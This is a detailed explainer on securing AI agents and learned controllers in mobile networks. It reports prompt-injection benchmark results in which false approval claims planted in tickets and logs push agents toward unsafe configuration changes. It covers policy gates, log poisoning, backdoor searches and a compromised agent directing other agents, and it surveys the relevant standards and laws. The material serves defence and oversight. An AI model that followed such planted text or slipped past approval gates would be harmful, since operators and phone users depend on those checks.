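A separate program can also decide whether a proposed repair may go ahead. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 130 invented scenarios from network operations. Three small open models read a ticket, alert, log or chat message and chose one of six simulated tools, such as fetching logs or changing a configuration. In 80 scenarios, the text contained an attack, such as a false claim that a manager had approved a change.

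The program, which the researchers call a policy gate, ignores that text and checks the operator's approval records. It allows a configuration change only if the records show a current approval for that tool, device and exact change, and only during the approved maintenance window. Otherwise it substitutes a harmless action, such as fetching logs.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
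|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions | 25.6% | 100% |
| Safety instructions, repeated after the untrusted text | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| A second call to the model, to judge the proposal | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Ban on all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 100% |

Safety instructions worked unevenly. With them, Llama 3.1 chose an unsafe action in 3.75 per cent of attacks and Qwen 2.5 in 63.75 per cent. They were also less effective against plausible lies (37.8 per cent unsafe actions) than against blunt commands (13.5 per cent).

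The gate's zero result is largely due to its design, since it checks for a matching approval record and no attack came with one. The gate would fail if an attacker could alter those records, so the agent must not be able to approve its own requests. The scenarios also end after one action, so they don't cover attacks that develop over several steps. Larger models might do better without the gate, but the gate's check doesn't depend on the model.

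An engineer who has read a convincing but false diagnosis may approve a harmful repair, so requiring human approval does not guarantee that a change is safe.

Narrow permissions limit the damage in that case too. Shah recommends letting agents read data freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking general command-line access and changes to permissions. Bose and Adyapak (2026), who work at the equipment maker Ericsson, also recommend minimal permissions and a check before an agent uses any tool in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models*. They describe the telecoms industry's defences for language models as immature. They warn that a compromised agent could direct other agents to collect sensitive logs or alter workflows, so each agent needs its own restricted access.

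For the six-cell network, the operator could limit the agent to a short list of repairs, such as restarting one cell's software. A separate program could allow one restart at a time, and only when protected counters show that the neighbouring cells have capacity for that cell's phones. An agent misled by a false log entry could then cause an unnecessary restart but couldn't install software.

### Tying a diagnosis to telemetry

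An engineer needs to see the evidence behind an agent's diagnosis to review it properly. Language models sometimes invent figures, and an invented error count looks the same as a real one in a report.

*Preventing Data Hallucinations in Agentic AI for Optical Network Troubleshooting* (Dötterl and Kuipers, 2026) describes a system from the equipment maker Adtran that addresses this problem. The system diagnoses faults in passive optical networks, which split the light from one fibre among many customers. The agent's instructions require it to insert references to the exact data, such as one customer unit's error counts between two times, instead of copying the data into its answer. A separate program then fetches and displays the original data. If a reference points to nothing, the engineer sees a warning, although this never happened in the team's experiments. The planned demonstration uses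 laboratory networks with deliberate fibre cuts and power failures. The paper reports no figures for diagnostic accuracy.

The references guarantee that the displayed data exist, but not that they are true or support the diagnosis. A log entry that an attacker wrote would display correctly, but the engineer would see that the diagnosis depended on a single odd line of text. An operator could also require at least one reference to a measurement that outsiders can't write.

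Comparing logs with other records can expose some false entries. *HunterAgent* (2026) tested a system that reconstructs intrusions from several kinds of log. When the attacker added false records amounting to 5 per cent of one machine's daily network-traffic log, the system's precision fell by 8.7 percentage points. According to the paper, comparison with the other logs reduced the attack's effect. An operations agent could get similar evidence from numerical consistency checks like those used to detect false telemetry.

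The comparison has to test the proposed cause as well as the symptom. In the "AI Oops" attacks, the attacker caused real errors, so the error counts agreed with the logs and only the explanation was false. If a log entry attributes errors in cell 4 to its current software version, the agent or the engineer could check whether the errors began when that version was installed and whether other cells with the same version have them too.

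Records of the agent's work help researchers correct a wrong diagnosis. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites work that split diagnosis into four logged stages, so researchers could identify the stage that failed, correct it and rerun the diagnosis from there.

### Should a language model run the network or only explain it?

In *Agents Should Replace Narrow Predictive AI as the Orchestrator in 6G AI-RAN*, Gajjar and Shah (2026) argue that a language model should coordinate a network's existing controllers and use them as tools. (This is Vijay Shah, not the Shah who wrote *LogJack*.) Today's learned controllers work separately and may conflict, for instance when one saves energy while another raises speeds. They also can't read a supplier's documentation or a written business goal, so engineers have to translate goals into numerical targets. The language model would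 settle the conflicts and do the translation.

They expect the objection that language models are too slow. In their design, a large model runs on the slower RIC, while small models on the near-real-time RIC adjust the targets and limits of ordinary controllers, which still make the fastest decisions. To guard against invented or faulty commands, other software would check each proposed command against formal rules and test it on a simulated copy of the network. The models would run on the operator's premises to protect private data.

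The position paper supports this mainly by argument. Its one experiment tested an agent that checks O-RAN test logs. Pasting the raw logs into the model's input made every answer wrong. Letting the agent retrieve data through a general-purpose tool gave accurate answers but used more than 1.6 million tokens, the units of text a model processes. A telecoms-specific tool cut token use by about 81 per cent without losing accuracy. The experiment shows that an agent needs well-organised data, but it doesn't test whether an agent can safely run a network.

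Evidence for the speed claims is also limited across the field. In *SoK*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 139 groups of papers on systems that interpret requests and make network decisions. Fifty groups claimed that their system was fast enough for a control loop or time limit, but only four supported the claim with matching measurements. All four systems included a step of conventional computation, so none relied on a language model or similar interpreter alone.

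Measuring one request at a time can greatly underestimate delays under load. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a system that met a 10-second limit for every isolated request met it for none when about five requests arrived each second. Suppose a system handles requests one at a time and each decision takes 0.3 seconds. Five requests per second bring 1.5 seconds of work every second, so the backlog grows by half a second each second. After 20 seconds, a new request has to wait 10 seconds.

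Control researchers have further doubts about putting a language model directly in a control loop. *When control meets large language models* (2026) lists inconsistent reasoning and numerical errors among the problems. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) concludes that the available guarantees weaken as a model is tied more closely to a fast loop. It describes an alternative in which the model sets targets or limits and a certified controller acts on them. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hussain, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) similarly assigns urgent decisions to small specialised models and gives language models a supporting role.

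Gajjar and Shah agree with the other side that a language model shouldn't make millisecond decisions. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it may change a controller's targets and limits without a person's approval. That authority can be enough to cause harm. If a false log entry leads the agent to raise the six-cell load target from 80 to 100 per cent, a controller that is working correctly will fill the cells. Gajjar and Shah concede that, without provable limits and better safeguards, planted text in logs leaves such networks "too vulnerable for real-world deployment".

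Present evidence favours the cautious view for any change the agent could make unsupervised. But "explain, don't control" is too simple as a safety rule. A false explanation can mislead the engineer who acts on it, and the rule also forbids small changes that a fixed program could keep safe. For example, the operator might let the agent choose a load target between 70 and 85 per cent. The worst choice, 85 per cent, would leave 15 points of spare capacity in each cell instead of 20, and the fallback controller would still be available.

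Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, describe a ladder of autonomy, in which each step up gives the agent more tools and requires stronger independent checks. Their survey found fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and help with diagnosis, and much less for agents that change configurations or run closed loops. For the six cells, the ladder might look like this:

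| What the agent may do | Example | Check outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read and explain | Explain why cell 4 restarted | A filter removes outsiders' text, and a separate program fetches the cited data |
| Draft a change | Suggest different handover settings | An engineer reviews the evidence and a trial on a simulated copy |
| Make a limited change | Set the load target between 70 and 85 per cent | A fixed program enforces the range and the time between changes |
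| Carry out a major repair | Install an older software version | The policy gate finds an approval for that exact change, and rollback is ready |

The operator could begin with the first two rows and add the third after testing the agent against attack text planted in a copy of the operator's logs. If the operator replaces the language model, the agent should return to the first row until it passes the same tests.

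## Meeting standards and laws, and presenting the evidence

An operator may have to show its security work to a regulator, or to a customer such as an ambulance service. Official documents give them some idea of what to ask for. Few are binding on operators yet, and most cover AI in general, so the operator has to work out how they apply to a program that moves phones between cells.

### Who has to comply, and since when

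The most practical guidance is the voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. Nine security agencies from seven countries wrote it, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Operational technology is equipment that senses or controls something physical, such as the gates of a dam. The examples don't include mobile networks, but much of the advice applies to them.

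Five days later, national standards bodies adopted ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223. ETSI is a European standards organisation for telecommunications. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the text and withdraw any conflicting standard. The deadline did not apply to network operators. The standard uses "shall" throughout, but it binds only those who choose to comply or whose contracts require it. The catalogue entry from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation behind the standard.

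ETSI gives separate duties to developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who deploy it. An operator that trains its own controller has both sets of duties.

In the United States, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a shared vocabulary for attacks such as evasion and poisoning. A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. It refers to "SI systems" because NIST is adopting the term "super intelligence" under an executive order of 29 September 2026. Neither edition imposes duties.

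NIST is also planning guidance for critical infrastructure. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) outlines the intended contents, including resistance to adversarial inputs and fail-safe operation. The April 2026 note is a plan, so nobody can comply with it yet. In December 2025, NIST issued a preliminary draft of a broader document that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI (Mondaq, *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*).

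The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already binds suppliers. It has required makers of digital products to report and patch vulnerabilities since September 2026, and its remaining duties apply from December 2027 (Telecompaper's *EU publishes guidance on new cybersecurity rules for connected devices*). A company that sells software for a RIC probably counts as a maker. General network security law, such as the EU's NIS2 Directive, applies to operators whether or not they use AI.

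### What the guidance asks for

The most relevant provision in ETSI's standard requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. They must also check the data and inputs they can access, and repeat those checks when they revise a model in response to feedback or continuous learning. Operators must test a system before deployment and log its actions.

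Several measures that help protect against false telemetry are only recommendations, marked "should". They include using independent security testers, being able to restore a known good state, and analysing logs for anomalies. An operator could therefore meet the logging requirement without checking its logs for signs of an attack.

The standard also sets no pass mark. A controller might withstand an attack that changes a reported load by 1 percentage point but fail when an attack changes it from 90 per cent to 30 per cent. Anyone who receives a statement of compliance should ask which attacks the tests covered and how much those attacks reduced service to phones. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers assessing compliance.

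CISA and its partners recommend checking an AI system's output against alternative sensors, setting safe operating limits, and deciding in advance when to return to conventional automation. They also tell operators to compare the expected number of false alarms with the number of genuine events. They say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for operational technology.

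The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, which is hard to apply to the six cells because nobody can approve a decision every second. But they also allow other arrangements, such as safety thresholds that create points where a person can step in. An engineer could approve each new model and each change to the limits, and be able to switch the controller off.

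Because most of this guidance is voluntary, contracts are the main way to make suppliers follow it. ETSI's standard requires developers to tell operators about threats the developers can't resolve. It also requires them to provide hashes, short digital fingerprints that show whether a model file has changed. CISA and its partners suggest that suppliers also list their software components, say where their models run, and let the operator disable AI features. TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* reports that the Norwegian operator Telenor wants its suppliers to give early notice of vulnerabilities so it can take other precautions before a patch is ready.

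O-RAN has the most relevant specifications. According to Al-Eryani, its security group works in 13 areas and added AI in 2024. The resulting controls protect models from tampering and theft, guard training data against poisoning, and include adversarial training.

3GPP has studied learned functions for load balancing and energy saving but has not finished its work on false measurement reports. ETSI has planned a report on AI security in telecoms, TR 104 051 (Cadzow, in *Polish presidency AI workshop*). The head of industry security at the GSMA, the operators' association, refers operators to ETSI's baseline standards and the GSMA's own security controls, FS.31 (RCR Wireless' *Powering security, but posing new risks*). She adds that most successful attacks still exploit simple weaknesses such as default passwords.

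### When the EU AI Act applies to a controller

The AI Act will make resistance to manipulation a legal duty for some learned controllers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For critical infrastructure, they now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into certain regulated products, such as lifts, has until 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed, whether or not the supporting standards are ready.

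A high-risk system already in service when the Act's rules for it take effect is covered by them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the six-cell controller goes live in 2026, it might stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Retraining it on the same inputs probably wouldn't count as a significant change, but giving it control of antenna power might. The operator should get legal advice before relying on either reading.

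The rules apply only if the controller is high-risk. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. Recital 55, an explanatory passage in the Act, defines that infrastructure by reference to another EU law, whose list includes public communications networks. The six cells therefore seem to qualify as critical digital infrastructure, so the remaining question is whether their controller is a safety component.

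According to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*, an AI system in a regulated product is a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure may endanger them. For infrastructure, recital 55 describes a narrower category of systems that directly protect people or the infrastructure itself, but that the infrastructure can function without. Its examples are water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls in data centres, and it excludes components used solely for cybersecurity.

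An ordinary load balancer seems more like an efficiency tool than a safety component, because the Commission's draft guidelines make a system's intended purpose the decisive test (Mondaq's *EU AI Act*). A faulty one could still fill a cell and block an emergency call, which would endanger someone's health. The intended purpose also includes what the provider says in its sales material (Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026)), so a supplier that advertises the same controller as a way to keep emergency calls connected during disasters would have a harder time arguing that it isn't a safety component.

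If a learned monitor triggers the fallback controller in order to keep emergency calls working, it may fit the definition better than the controller it monitors.

The operator can't avoid the classification by having an engineer approve the decisions. Splitting the work between an rApp and an xApp probably wouldn't help either, since the Commission's draft guidelines assess linked systems as a whole. The guidelines date from May 2026, and the Commission expects to finish them before the duties apply. National authorities will probably use them as a benchmark, but they aren't binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

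If the controller is high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life:

- The provider, usually the developer, has to state the system's accuracy and how it measured it.
- The system has to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in its surroundings. Backup and fail-safe plans are among the suggested methods.
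- It has to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its behaviour. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data and against inputs designed to make the model err.

The word "unauthorised" could cause disputes, because the 40 ordinary phones in cell 4 have valid subscriptions and the dishonest operator in the APATE experiment had permission to report its cell's measurements. A regulator could argue that permission to use a network doesn't include manipulating its controller.

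An operator that deploys someone else's high-risk system has a related duty under Article 26. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, though representative data can still contain false readings.

Providers of high-risk systems for critical infrastructure assess their own compliance and don't need outside approval. They will be able to rely on harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption of compliance once the EU's Official Journal lists them (Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026)). EN 304 223 doesn't appear to be one of these, so following it may help an operator show compliance without creating that presumption.

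### Does anyone require evidence about the network's true state?

Most security controls verify that data and software are authentic and that commands come from authorized senders. A controller can satisfy all of these controls and still send phones to a full cell. The table compares how far each document goes beyond them.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Closest it comes to the network's true state |
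|---|---|---|
| Guidance from CISA and its partners | Voluntary | Recommends alternative sensors and thresholds for leaving AI control |
| ETSI's EN 304 223 | Voluntary unless a contract or law adopts it | Requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs |
| NIST's attack taxonomy | 2025 edition final, new draft open for comment | Defines attacks but sets no duties |
| NIST's critical-infrastructure profile | Planned | Gives an example of monitoring for conditions outside those verified in advance |
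| O-RAN's security documents | AI work under way since 2024 | Nothing, according to Al-Eryani |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to high-risk infrastructure systems from 2 December 2027 | Requires resilience to errors, inconsistencies and manipulated inputs |

None of them explicitly requires evidence that an action suits the network's true state. CISA and its partners come closest in practice because they recommend a second sensor, which can show that a reported load is wrong. But they don't require one or say that it must be out of the attacker's reach. ETSI's standard and the AI Act require resistance to attack. That requirement is broad enough for a strict assessor to ask for evidence that actions suit the network's true state, though a lenient one might accept encryption and a few tests with altered inputs.

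Al-Eryani argues that O-RAN's gap is built into its approach, which settles an application's permissions in advance even though whether an action is right depends on conditions at the time. O-RAN specifies how to resolve conflicts between applications, but that process doesn't compare an action with the condition of the network. Part of Al-Eryani's evidence is that neither "measurement" nor "fallback" appears in O-RAN's study of zero trust, a security approach that verifies every request. That is suggestive, but one study can't represent 13 areas of work, and his paper proposes a way to fill the gap. An operator should check the current specifications before repeating his conclusion to a supplier.

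Requiring a second sensor wouldn't close the gap completely. It could expose a compromised base station's false report, but not an attack by the 40 ordinary phones, because the load they create is real.

A standard could usefully require the operator to name the attackers it considered, list the measurements each one can't alter, and show whether those measurements are enough to detect an unsafe condition. If they aren't, the operator would have to show what limits the harm. It would be unreasonable to demand proof of the network's true state at every moment, because some networks don't have enough trustworthy measurements to determine it.

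### TM Forum and proof that agents stay within bounds

The industry association TM Forum is working on the related problem of how an operator can prove what an autonomous agent did. TelecomTV reports that in a survey TM Forum ran with IBM, 72 per cent of communications providers believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14 per cent could produce evidence for it. If both figures are shares of everyone surveyed, at least four in five of the providers that trusted their AI had no such evidence.

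In October 2026, TM Forum announced a certification for AI governance, developed with Accenture and ten founding operators. It covers policy, people, process and platform controls, and operators must provide evidence that these controls work. Guy Lupo, who leads TM Forum's work on trustworthy AI, says an operator's logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct a decision, including which agent acted, what data and instructions it had, and whether the action was within its permissions.

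At a TM Forum hackathon in Dallas that month, 40 teams built controls for a simulated autonomous network. The winning team, from Infosys, demonstrated a system that stopped operations that crossed a set limit and passed the decision to a person. The event showed that such controls can be built, but TelecomTV gives no figures for how well they resisted an attacker.

For the six cells, an operator could prove afterwards that the controller obeyed the limit of ten load-balancing arrivals per cell in any ten minutes. If *A*<sub>*c*</sub>(*t*) is the number of such arrivals in cell *c* during the 600 seconds before time *t*, an auditor would check that

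*A*<sub>*c*</sub>(*t*) ≤ 10 for every cell *c* and every time *t*

except where a protected counter had confirmed that there was room. It is enough to check just after each arrival, since the count can't rise at any other time. The auditor would also compare the log with the central unit's handover records, in case someone had deleted entries.

This would be strong evidence that the controller stayed within bounds, but not that its decisions were good. A controller that sent ten phones to the wrong cell would pass. The limit therefore needs its own justification, based on how much harm the permitted moves can do.

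### An assurance case for the six cells

An assurance case sets out that justification. It starts with one claim, divides it into smaller ones, and attaches evidence to each. A reader can then see what the operator is relying on and which parts of the argument are weak.

A claim such as "the controller is secure" is too vague to test. The six-cell operator could instead claim:

*No attacker on the operator's list can manipulate the learned controller so that more than 12 of the 600 phones fall below a usable data rate for longer than five seconds, beyond those that would do so under the fallback controller alone.*

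Twelve phones are one in 50, the limit suggested earlier for the attack tests. The claim compares the AI controller with the fallback because 40 large downloads can overload cell 4 whichever controller is running. But a poor fallback would make the claim easier to meet, so the case also has to show that the fallback gives acceptable service.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known gap |
|---|---|---|
| The operator knows every input and who can change it | A trace of each number to its origin, and permissions exported from the running RIC | Records may omit a supplier's remote access |
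| Protected counters reveal each cell's load | The placement calculation, with its noise margin and live noise measurements | An intruder in a base station may alter its counter |
| The controller stays within the harm limit under attack | Simulator results for each attacker on the list | The search may miss the worst attack |
| The model has no known backdoor | Supplier records, a signed package and a search for triggers | An unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there is none |
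| A separate program limits load-balancing moves | A review of its code, and a recount of the logged moves | Customers' own traffic can use up the remaining capacity |
| The fallback takes over in time and gives acceptable service | Simulator runs from the worst loads, and a supervised trial on a busy evening | Neighbouring cells may have no room |

The operator would need to collect the evidence described here. Until it does, each row is a plan and should be labelled as one in the case.

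The sub-claims also have to work together. Suppose cell 4 is at 90 per cent and the controller wrongly sends it ten phones. Each adds about 0.9 points, so they bring the load to 99 per cent. The limit prevents an overload by only 1 point, which a surge in customers' own traffic could use up in a second. The case therefore also depends on the fallback, which would take over when the eighth phone brought the load to about 97 per cent.

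If two protections depend on the same measurement, they can fail together. Suppose the limits and the fallback each fail to stop 5 per cent of attacks, independently of each other. Both would then fail in 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent of attacks. But a false reading from a protected counter can lift the limit on arrivals and also keep the fallback from starting. If attackers manage this in 2 per cent of attacks, the chance that both protections fail becomes

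0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025 = 0.022

or about 2.2 per cent, nine times as high. These percentages are invented, but the pattern is general. The operator could reduce the dependence by adding a higher limit on arrivals that no measurement can lift.

If *n* random trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. So 300 runs without a failure suggest a rate below 1 per cent for conditions like those in the trials. An attacker doesn't choose conditions at random, so the case should report how the tester searched for harmful inputs as well as the number of runs.

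The operator then has to decide how to handle each gap. It could install a counter outside cell 4's base station, for example on the link that carries the cell's traffic. If that costs too much, the operator could remove the base-station intruder from the list of attackers and state the exclusion next to the main claim. Someone who didn't build the controller should review these decisions, for the same reason that ETSI recommends independent testers.

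### Events that reopen the case

An assurance case describes a particular controller in a particular network, and both will change. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Its standard also requires a new threat review when someone adds or changes a configuration option. The six-cell operator could specify in advance which parts of its assurance case to review after each kind of change.

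| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The operator retrains or replaces the model | Attack tests, the search for triggers, and decisions compared with those of older versions |
| The controller gets a new data source, or another application gets permission to write to its inputs | The list of inputs and writers, then the tests for any new attacker |
| A cell joins the network, leaves it or switches off at night | Counter placement, and the fallback's room to move phones |
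| A protected counter fails, or its software changes | Counter placement without it, until the operator has tested it |
| Someone changes a limit or the load target | The largest possible harm, and the load at which the fallback takes over |
| A supplier or researcher reports a new kind of attack | The list of attackers and the attack tests |
| Customers lose service while the telemetry looks normal | The whole case, starting with the protected counters |

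Checking every arrangement of cells could take a while. If all six can switch off independently, there are 63 combinations with at least one cell on. If only two ever switch off, there are four, and the operator can check those in advance.

Many changes affect only part of the case. Suppose the operator gives the rApp an events calendar from an outside company so that it can adjust the load target before a concert. The operator would add the company and anyone who can submit an event to the list of writers. If a fixed program keeps the target between 70 and 85 per cent, a false entry can at worst move it to the wrong end of that range. The operator would repeat the attack tests and the fallback trial at both ends, but wouldn't need to move the counters or search the xApp's model for a backdoor again.

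Gradual changes may not trigger a review. If traffic in cell 3 grows by half a percentage point a month, the cell will be 6 points busier after a year. At 0.9 points per phone, it will have room for six or seven fewer phones from cell 4. The case should therefore have an expiry date, even if nothing on the list has happened.
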